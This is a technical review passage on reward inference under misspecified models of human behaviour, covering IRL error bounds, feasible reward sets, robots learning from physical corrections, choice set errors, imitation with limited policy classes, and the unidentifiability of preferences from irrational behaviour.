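The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position, which had 32 possible values, and the learner used 10,000 observations at a time. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed the craft sideways or had not finished learning to play.

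In a test with people, Hong and colleagues recorded ten players and trained a single policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner's model followed the imitation policy with probability $\alpha$ and a near-optimal policy otherwise. As $\alpha$ rose, both the divergence and the reward error fell.

These results are encouraging, but the learner had only one number to infer each time. The human test was also easier than improving a model in practice, because it moved the learner's model along a direct path to the truth, while researchers don't know which changes to their model lead there. The reward error shrank smoothly along that path, and it had to disappear at $\alpha=1$, where the learner's model was identical to the demonstrator.

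### Why the two sets of theorems disagree

The two papers seem to contradict each other most directly about discounting. Hong and colleagues prove that if the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average KL divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|\mathcal A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, this comes to 200 nats, which is far too large to be useful. Still, it shrinks to zero as the factors approach each other, and the reward error must shrink with it if $c$ is fixed. Skalse and Abate found that no discount factor is close enough to the true one to guarantee a small error.

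Both results hold because strong log-concavity excludes the reward functions that Skalse and Abate's theorem relies on. In the loan example, a person who was indifferent to money and one who valued it behaved identically at the assumed discount factor. Every reward function on the line between theirs produces the same behavior, so the log-probabilities are constant along that line, which makes $c$ zero and the bound infinite. In the gridworlds, the value of the goal was the only unknown, and no two reward functions produced identical behavior.

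Hong and colleagues also assume that a unique reward fits the data best, because they treat identifiability as a separate question from misspecification. The loan example shows that the two questions interact. Skalse and Abate object that the uniqueness assumption fails in most real problems, and that Hong and colleagues barely examine strong log-concavity, a rather opaque condition.

The papers also measure error differently. Suppose a customer values tea 0.1 more than coffee, and the same habit as before makes the learner infer that coffee is worth 0.1 more. The squared error is 0.04, the same as for the customer who strongly preferred coffee. But the learner has reversed this customer's preference, so the STARC distance is 1, the worst possible. The customer loses only 0.1 in value per drink, but the mistake could matter more if someone uses the inferred reward in another environment.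 Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions, so they don't bound how well a policy based on the inferred reward would perform.

Finally, their theorem averages over the states that one person visits, while Skalse and Abate count a model as failing if it misleads the learner about even one possible person. The optimistic theorem is therefore more relevant when designers can specify everything about a reward except a few numbers, and the pessimistic ones when the learner must work out what someone wants from scratch.

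### What a practitioner could check

A practitioner can compute the assumed model's curvature without human data. Checking for flat or nearly flat directions across the range of possible parameters also reveals most identification problems.

The KL divergence in the bound is harder to measure because it compares the person's behavior with the model's predictions under the true reward, which nobody knows. The divergence at the estimated reward is easy to measure but can be misleadingly small. In the coffee example, a model with $\theta=1.2$ predicts the customer's purchases perfectly, so its divergence is zero even though the estimate is wrong. One way to estimate the divergence at the true reward is to give people a task with a known goal, such as landing on a marked pad, and measure how far they depart from the model. This assumes that people have the same biases when they pursue their own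 goals.

Hong and colleagues bound the distance between the pseudo-true parameters and the true ones, and more data doesn't reduce that distance. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with $n$ demonstrations, the squared error in the directions that affect behaviour shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, even if the model is wrong. Earlier guarantees for imitation by IRL improved only as $1/\sqrt n$. But the estimate still approaches the pseudo-true parameters rather than the true ones.

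### A demonstrator who is nearly optimal

Some recent work replaces the detailed model of a person's mistakes with a limit on how much reward the mistakes lose. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. This reduces the ambiguity of watching someone in a single environment. In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose the most informative mazes needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through all the mazes reached with 100 demonstrations.

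The main theorems assume that the expert follows the learner's model exactly, but an extension allows for mistakes. It assumes that the expert acts as the model predicts for a reward close to their own, and loses at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ by doing so in any environment. A policy based on the learned reward then loses at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{mis}}$ plus a sampling error. More demonstrations shrink the sampling error but not the part due to the expert's mistakes.

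The extension requires the same nearby reward to explain the expert's behaviour in every environment. This requirement can be met if the learner misjudges how random the expert is, since that error only rescales the reward. It isn't met for a customer who reaches for whatever is next to the till, because the learner would overestimate their liking for coffee in one shop and for tea in another. The experiments didn't test the extension because their experts followed the model exactly.

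### Returning every reward that fits

Another approach is to report all the rewards that are consistent with what the analyst is willing to assume. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, assume only that the demonstrator's policy $\pi^E$ falls short of the best possible by an amount between $L$ and $U$. The *feasible set* is then

$$\big\{R:\ L\le\max_\pi J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi^E)\le U\big\},$$

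where $J_R(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$.

Suppose the customer who buys coffee on 73% of visits and tea on the rest loses an average of at most 0.1 in reward per visit through mistakes. If coffee is better by $x$, the average loss is $0.27x$, so $x$ is at most 0.37. If tea is better by $x$, the average loss is $0.73x$, so $x$ is at most 0.14. The feasible set runs from tea being better by 0.14 to coffee being better by 0.37. It therefore allows for a customer who slightly prefers tea but buys coffee out of habit, which the Boltzmann model excludes.

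Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning the whole feasible set is impractical with very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in a few known features. They propose calculating the shortfall for one candidate reward at a time, which gives a graded measure of how well that reward fits the demonstrations. With $d$ features and $H$ steps, the number of samples needed to estimate shortfalls to within $\epsilon$ grows roughly as $H^5d^2/\epsilon^2$, regardless of the number of states. The rate is the same for optimal and suboptimal demonstrators.

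A set of rewards doesn't determine which option to choose, so Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. Serving the customer coffee loses at most 0.14 and serving tea at most 0.37, so they choose coffee. The worst-case loss also indicates whether the data are good enough for the purpose. If 0.14 is too much to risk, someone needs to collect more information.

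If the analyst needs a single estimate of the reward, the centre of the feasible set has the smallest worst-case error. At the centre, coffee is better by about 0.12. However, the centre itself may not be feasible. Suppose the analyst also knows that the mistakes reduce the reward by at least 0.05 per visit. The feasible set then splits in two, with either tea better by 0.07 to 0.14 or coffee better by 0.19 to 0.37, and the centre falls in the gap.

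The worst-case rule needs a limit on the size of rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which every policy has an unlimited worst-case loss without that limit, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. The paper uses the average of the feasible rewards instead.

Several imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set further. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on each demonstrator's shortfall and keep only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. They prove two bounds on how far truly optimal behaviour could fall short under any remaining reward. One is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has low limits. The other can be small even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, but this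 requires that, for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator is near their limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one.

An experiment tested this on a 20×20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Under the inferred reward, truly optimal behaviour fell short by 0.389 on average with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. For a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats what most demonstrators do as a sign of what is rewarding, and most of them ignored any given portal.

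In a similar test, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool. The trained model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method.

These guarantees all require limits high enough to keep the true reward in the set. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with high ones and lowering them while monitoring performance on separate data. The demonstrations alone can't show that an upper limit is too strict, because a reward that values everything equally makes every demonstrator optimal and so satisfies any limit. If the customer really prefers tea by 0.2, they lose an average of 0.146 per visit by buying coffee 73% of the time. A limit of 0.1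 then excludes their true preference, but many other rewards still fit their purchases.

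## A robot corrected about something it cannot represent

The guarantees for a nearly correct human model assume that the true reward is among those the learner considers. This assumption can easily fail for a household robot. Its designers choose a short list of *features*, which are quantities a person might care about, such as the height of a cup above the table or its distance from a laptop. The robot then learns how much each feature matters. If someone cares about something that isn't on the list, every weighting of the features is wrong.

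*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm because it is carrying a cup too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and the push also brings the cup nearer to the table, so the robot infers that she wants the cup lower.

### How the wrong feature gets the credit

The robot gives each path $x$ a cost

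$$\theta\cdot\Phi(x)=\sum_i\theta_i\,\Phi_i(x),$$

where $\Phi_i(x)$ is the total of feature $i$ along the path and $\theta_i$ is its weight. It follows the path with the lowest cost. When someone pushes the arm, the robot bends the rest of its planned path $x_R$ in the direction of the push and treats the result, $x_D$, as the path the person wants. The standard rule for learning from the push is

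$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If the push lowers a feature's total, the robot raises the weight on that feature.

Suppose two features matter, the cup's height and its closeness to the person, and the path has ten points left. The push moves the cup 20 cm further from her at each point and, because the arm swings in an arc, 5 cm lower. In metres, the total for closeness falls by 2 and the total for height by 0.5. With $\alpha=1$ and both weights starting at zero, a robot that represents both features gives closeness a weight of 2 and height a weight of 0.5, so the feature she meant to correct gets the larger weight. A robot that represents only height also gives it a weight of 0.5. It then carries the cup lower but just as close to her. If she repeats the push, the weight on height rises to 1.

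Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the robot update only the weight of the feature that a correction changes most, because people often disturb other features by accident. That would help the robot that represents both features, but not the one that represents only height. Keeping a probability for every weighting wouldn't help that robot either, because every weighting it can consider is wrong.

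### Estimating how rational the person appears

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose that the robot check whether any of its hypotheses explains what the person did. They use the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a path $x$ is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x))$. Designers usually fix $\beta$, but here the robot infers it together with the weights $\theta$. The length of $\theta$ must be fixed at 1 because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would leave the predictions unchanged.

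Suppose there are three paths, with costs of 0, 1 and 2 under some weighting. If the person takes the lowest-cost path, $\beta=3$ gives that choice a probability of 95% and $\beta=0$ gives it 33%, so the robot infers a high $\beta$. If they take the highest-cost path, the probabilities are 0.2% and 33%, so the robot infers a $\beta$ near zero. When the inferred $\beta$ is low under every weighting, the robot has reason to think it lacks a feature. It also learns little about the weights, because at $\beta=0$ the predictions are the same under every weighting.

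This calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm, so the method uses a short cut for pushes. Let $u_H$ be the push and $u^*$ the weakest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The estimate is

$$\hat\beta=\frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the cost of effort. This value maximises the part of the log-likelihood that depends on $\beta$,

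$$-\beta\lambda\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u^*\|^2\big)+\tfrac k2\log\beta.$$

The idea is that people don't waste effort, so a push that seems wasteful probably had some other purpose.

In a simplified two-dimensional version, the push has a strength of 4 sideways and 1 downwards. For a robot that represents only height, the weakest push with the same effect is 1 straight down. With $\lambda=1$, the wasted effort is $17-1=16$ and $\hat\beta$ is about 0.06. If someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a strength of 1 and slips sideways by 0.2, the wasted effort is $1.04-1=0.04$ and $\hat\beta$ is 25.

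To learn which values count as low, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes whose purpose they knew. The robot uses these to estimate the probability $p$ that its features explain a new push, and scales the usual update accordingly:

$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\,p\,\big(\Phi(x_D)-\Phi(x_R)\big).$$

With $p=0.1$, the push in the example raises the weight on height by 0.05 instead of 0.5. In the full method, $p$ depends on both the new weights and $\hat\beta$, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

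### Tests with people

In the first test, 12 people guided a seven-joint robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and closeness to a laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weighting. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, its confidence was low under every weighting.

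Another 12 people each gave the arm a single push to correct one feature. On average, $\hat\beta$ was higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting ($p=0.0017$).

Twelve people corrected a robot while it learned four tasks. On the two tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behaviour ended up closer to the intended path when it estimated $\beta$ than when it used the standard rule ($p=0.001$). There was no significant difference on the other two. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated $\beta$ ($p=0.0046$), but they did not report that it performed the task better or understood them better. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a push keeps the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

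The researchers calibrated the method on pushes that concerned the same features as the test tasks, so the results don't show how well it would work with an unfamiliar feature.

### Careless people and lucky fits

A low $\hat\beta$ can occur because the robot lacks a feature, the person is careless, or the Boltzmann model describes people badly, and the robot can't tell which from $\hat\beta$ alone. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a limited set of features from a wrong model of behaviour.

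In one of their tests, the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for. The path with the lowest cost drops to the table at once and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked to the robot like a poor attempt, and it needed all 12 to identify the aim clearly. For the same reason, a robot with all the right features might ignore someone whose pushes are clumsy.

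The robot can also make the opposite mistake and be confident in a wrong hypothesis. When people started from a different position, some paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it far from the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Its confidence fell once it also saw paths that passed near the laptop.

More data may not always help, because the customer who buys coffee out of habit would look rational no matter how many purchases the robot saw. Like White's test for misspecification, this check can find only errors that make the model fit badly.

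Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but more likely that some weighting of them will fit any particular push by chance. Bobu and colleagues conclude that robots with richer hypothesis classes need more, and more varied, data to detect misspecification.

The researchers suggest that when confidence is low, a robot could discard the push and carry on, or stop and ask. Carrying on is reasonable only if the original plan was safe, and a person who pushes the arm away from her body may be telling the robot it wasn't.

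### Mistakes about what the person could have chosen

A robot with all the right features can still go wrong if it misjudges which options a person had, as with the commuter who drives because the station has no lift. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) classifies these mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a choice depends on what else was available, but the robot calculates it using a different set of options from the one the person had. The classification covers only choices in both sets, because a choice outside the robot's set makes the mistake obvious.

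The letter in each class name is A if the person could have chosen the best option across both sets, and B if only the robot's set contains it. The number describes how the robot's set differs from the person's. There is no B1, because 1 means that the robot has no options the person lacks.

| Class | Could the person choose the best option? | Robot's set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
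| A2 | Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

These figures come from simulated people who crossed four grids containing lava and a goal, with 24 trials per class. Regret is how much less reward the robot got than a robot that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake happened to help. The median was zero in every class because many mistakes didn't change the robot's best path. The mean for B3 is high because of a few very bad outcomes, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

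A shopping example, adapted from the paper, shows why B3 is dangerous. A shop sells a plain pack of peanuts worth 2 to a customer, a flashy pack worth 1 and a tiny pack worth 0. The customer overlooks the plain pack and buys the flashy one. The robot considers only these values and the reverse, in which the plain pack is worth 0 and the tiny pack 2. It starts by treating the two as equally likely and assumes $\beta=1$.

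If the robot knows that the customer saw only the flashy and tiny packs, one purchase raises the probability of the true values to 73%. If it assumes that the customer saw all three (class B2), the probability stays at 50%, because the flashy pack ranks in the middle under both the true and the reversed values. If it assumes that the customer saw the plain and flashy packs but not the tiny one (class B3), the probability falls to 27% after one purchase and 0.7% after five, because the customer appears to have rejected the better pack, the plain one, every time. The reversed values explain these purchases very well, so a check on $\hat\beta$ would not detect the error.

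In B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set, which makes the robot learn the opposite of the truth. In B2, the robot's set also contains everything the person rejected, so their choice can't be the worst option unless it was the only one they had.

The results for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either the set they actually have or the set the robot assumes, and that any two sets are equally likely to occur in either role. Swapping the sets turns every loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. But this is an average over helpful and harmful mistakes, so a designer whose mistakes all go in one direction can't count on them to cancel.

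Another test used a more natural bias. The simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered a path that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best path was long and crossed lava, so the robot inferred badly wrong weights, with a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely, but can also produce B2 errors. Including the commuter's train is a B2 error if the commuter would have preferred to take it, and to correct the error the robot has to find out that the commuter can't get to the platform.

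### Asking for the missing feature

A robot could ask the person to teach it the missing feature instead of ignoring a push it can't explain. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*. When $\hat\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot asks for *feature traces*, movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away, then repeats this in other directions.

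The robot trains a small neural network to give each state a value that falls along every trace. A trace of 39 states, the average in the paper's comparison, supplies 741 ordered pairs of states, so a few traces provide a lot of training data. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the original push to work out how much the feature matters.

In three tasks with a real arm, this method recovered the reward more accurately than a neural network that learned it directly from demonstrations, regardless of the amount of data. In a simulator, 12 people with technical backgrounds taught features almost as accurately as experts did, although the researchers had told them which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues note that people might not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort. The network also struggled when it received both the positions and the orientations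 of the arm's parts, because the two were correlated. The researchers therefore gave it only the relevant kind. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to people who teach every feature separately before showing the robot how to combine them.

Feature traces can be ambiguous too. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found that none of the four models they tested could identify the laptop from such traces. When they kept the robot's motion the same and moved the laptop instead, one model learned to avoid the laptop, two learned to avoid too wide an area, and the 2020 method still failed. The researchers made all the traces themselves, so it isn't yet clear how well other people would make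 them.

A related problem arises when the robot has the right feature but can't tell whether people care about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality parameter $\beta_i$. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects behaviour, so the robot can't tell from demonstrations whether a person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, names one it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

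In a study with 12 people, naming the feature improved the robot's normalised reward by 0.021. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it had learned. The improvement depended on giving the new demonstrations more weight for the named feature and less for the others. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017 when the feature was named. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were not significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to attend to.

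### Copying the person instead

If the robot only has to do the same task in the same surroundings, it could copy the person without working out what they want. This avoids the need for a correct reward but raises a different realizability problem, because the robot may be unable to do what the person does. For example, a humanoid robot learning basketball might not be able to jump high enough to dunk. The person's policy then lies outside the robot's *policy class*, the set of policies it can carry out.

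Small errors can then add up. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each worth 1 point, and the learner has a 1% chance of a mistake at every step. The expected loss is 1 point if a mistake loses only the point for that step, but about 37 if it also loses the points for all later steps. In the worst case, the loss from copying demonstrations without practice grows with the square of the number of steps when mistakes are rare.

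Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, ask when a learner can avoid this. Let $V^\pi$ be the value of a policy $\pi$, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy and $\Pi$ a finite policy class. Each policy produces some distribution of states and actions. Let $D$ be the total absolute difference between the expert's distribution and the closest one that a policy in $\Pi$ can produce. They give an algorithm that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, returns a policy $\hat\pi$ satisfying

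$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\hat\pi}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[3D+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right)\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of expert samples and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. More samples shrink the second term. The first depends on how closely the best available policy can match the expert, and no amount of data reduces it.

So the demonstrations can contain enough information even if the learner can't reproduce them. But the algorithm must know exactly how the environment works and compare every pair of policies. With a million policies, that means about 500 billion comparisons.

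Zeyu Jia and colleagues (2024) proved that no algorithm can be fast in every case. In some problems with $H$ steps, finding a nearly optimal policy takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the policy class, which can be as large as $2^H$, or about a million billion for 50 steps. This lower bound holds even if the learner can query how good any action would be if the expert took over afterwards.

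A practical guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues consider the states that the expert visits and compare the best improvement that any actions could make to the learner's current policy with the best that its policy class allows. Let $\epsilon_\Pi$ be the largest gap between the two, over all current policies in the class and all reward functions in a class $\mathcal R$. Their second algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between finding a reward function that makes the expert look better than the learner and improving the learner's policy under it. With unlimited expert data, the average $\bar\pi$ of the policies it produces satisfies

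$$V^{\pi_E}-V^{\bar\pi}\le H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of rounds and $\epsilon$ is the error in improving the policy. More computation reduces the last two terms. The first is due to misspecification and grows only in proportion to $H$ if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays constant. But each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so the loss can never exceed $H$ anyway, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is below 1.

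The algorithm saves time by starting its practice runs partway through the task. Earlier methods started them from states the expert had reached. The basketball robot would then practise the end of a dunk it can never begin, when it would do better to practise a layup. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that adding starting states from policies the learner can carry out can help.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier across the expert's route. In the harder version, GUITAR was the only one of the methods using practice to solve the maze. However, its starting states came from the best policy the learner could carry out, and a designer wouldn't normally have that policy.

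The bound for GUITAR also assumes that the true reward function belongs to $\mathcal R$. If no function in $\mathcal R$ depends on the distance between the cup and the person, the robot could match the expert under all of them and still carry the cup too close to her. The slower algorithm compares states and actions directly, so it doesn't need this assumption, but the states must record where she is standing.

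## Learning a person's biases and preferences from the same behaviour

A learner could estimate the behavioural model and the reward from the same data, instead of choosing the behavioural model in advance. The hypothesis class would then contain the true process, whatever biases the person has.

Take the customer who buys coffee on 73% of visits. Let $x$ be how much more coffee is worth to them than tea, and suppose that habit adds $b$ to the log-odds of picking up coffee, because it is next to the till. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so

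$$\beta x+b=1.$$

The Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$ leaves out habit, so $b=0$ and $x=1$. If the learner also estimates $\beta$, $x$ can be any positive number. If it estimates $b$ as well, $x$ can be any number. Only this largest class includes the true value for a customer who slightly prefers tea, say $-0.5$, but the record can't distinguish it from any other value.

Moving the tea next to the till would help. Suppose the customer then buys coffee on only 12% of visits, a log-odds of $-2$. If habit pulls equally hard towards whichever drink is nearer, then $\beta x-b=-2$, and the two equations give $\beta x=-0.5$ and $b=1.5$. But with $\beta=1$, a customer with no habits who values a drink 1.5 more when it is nearer would make the same purchases. An assistant sent to the counter should fetch tea for the first customer and whichever drink is nearer for the second.

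### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and the *planner* $p$ turns reward functions into policies. They assume the learner knows the policy $\pi=p(R)$ perfectly, in every situation, but sees neither $p$ nor $R$, so further observation can't help. For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$, because $p$ can simply return $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

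Suppose a customer prefers either coffee or tea and makes one choice. Four planners could turn that preference into a choice: choose the preferred drink, choose the other one, always choose coffee, and always choose tea. With two possible preferences, that makes eight pairs of planner and preference. If the customer buys coffee, four pairs still fit, two for each preference. A learner that started with equal probabilities for all eight is therefore as unsure about the preference as before. With more situations there are more possible planners, but the pairs that fit are still split evenly between the two preferences.

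Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that favouring simple explanations doesn't help separate a person's biases from their preferences. Simplicity is the usual way to choose between explanations that fit the same data. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and people choose among them by preferring the smooth ones.

Suppose the shop swaps the positions of the two drinks from day to day, and the customer always takes the one next to the till. The customer actually prefers tea by 0.3, but reaches past the nearer drink only if they like the other one better by at least 0.5. Each pair in the table predicts every purchase correctly.

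| Planner | Reward | What an assistant should fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearer drink unless the other is better by 0.5 | Tea 0.3, coffee 0 | Tea |
| Always takes the best option | Nearer drink 1, other 0 | The nearer drink |
| Takes the nearer drink whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Always takes the worst option | Nearer drink −1, other 0 | The other drink |
| Takes the nearer drink unless the other is worse by 0.5 | Tea −0.3, coffee 0 | Coffee |

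The top row is the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three *degenerate* and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Running the planner on the reward is a short step that turns any pair that fits into the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few extra lines also turn a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The second row, for example, gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and its planner chooses the action with the highest reward. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the simplest possible. The bottom row is the intended pair with two minus signs added, so simplicity barely distinguishes a reward function from its opposite either.

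Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its reward, because such a planner runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still meet this requirement by using one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

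To conclude that a learner would prefer a degenerate pair, one also has to show that the intended pair is much longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but leave it as a conjecture. The intended pair has to specify the size of every bias, for example how much more irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with themselves.

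This is the weakest part of the argument, because a complicated mechanism can still be the shortest description of what it produces. If brains apply a planner to a stored reward, the intended pair might be the shortest program for human behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. A similar argument would seem to undermine physics, since a "law" that merely lists everything that happens fits the evidence perfectly.

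Still, a slightly shorter description is weak evidence for a hypothesis. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a ten-bit advantage gives odds of about 1,000 to one, but the choice of programming language can easily reverse that advantage. In a language whose basic operation is to minimise, a planner that always takes the worst option is shorter to write than one that always takes the best. It's also far from clear that brains are divided into a planner and a reward.

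Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the largest loss possible. The person's behaviour can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is.

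### Learning the planner with a neural network

In 2019, Shah and colleagues tested whether a few such assumptions are enough. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the planner that always takes the worst option, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the person's reward in some of the tasks.

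Their planner was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the steps for calculating an optimal policy. Training can change those steps to fit a bias. Gradient descent can adjust the planner to reproduce the behaviour while the rewards stay fixed, or adjust the rewards while the planner stays fixed.

In the version with known rewards, the network learned the planner from 7,000 tasks and then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, it first learned to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks.

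The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around 14×14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. The six types were an optimal agent, a Naive and a Sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and two agents that were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a Boltzmann-noisy version, making 12 demonstrators in total. The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

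| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn both, starting from optimal | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Learn both, with no starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Assume near-optimal, exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues concluded that approximating planning with a neural network lost much more reward than learning biases gained. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact calculation recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Their conclusion is fair for the demonstrators without noise. For the noisy ones, the exact planner's assumption was badly wrong, and learning the planner nearly doubled the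 score.

The results for the version with no starting point are what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. It recovered almost none of the reward, yet it predicted behaviour best for every one of the 12 demonstrators. The researchers tested prediction on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. For the optimal demonstrator, this version predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner and 25.7% for the exact planner, which recovered nearly all of the reward. High accuracy is hard to achieve because several actions are often equally good. But predicting what someone will do, even in new surroundings, is poor evidence that a learner has learned what they want.

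The reward score is also fairly lenient. An assistant can do well in these grids by finding the best square and staying there, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the other values are right.

### Starting from known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the planner. It trains a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using examples where the true reward is known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the network scored close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator, and at least as well as the method that learns a planner from known rewards. Much of the loss that discouraged Shah and colleagues therefore came from their choice of planner, and that loss no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

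The method can even learn a reward from a demonstrator who isn't trying to earn it. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the goal. An arm trained on the inferred reward moved the object 82% of the way on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

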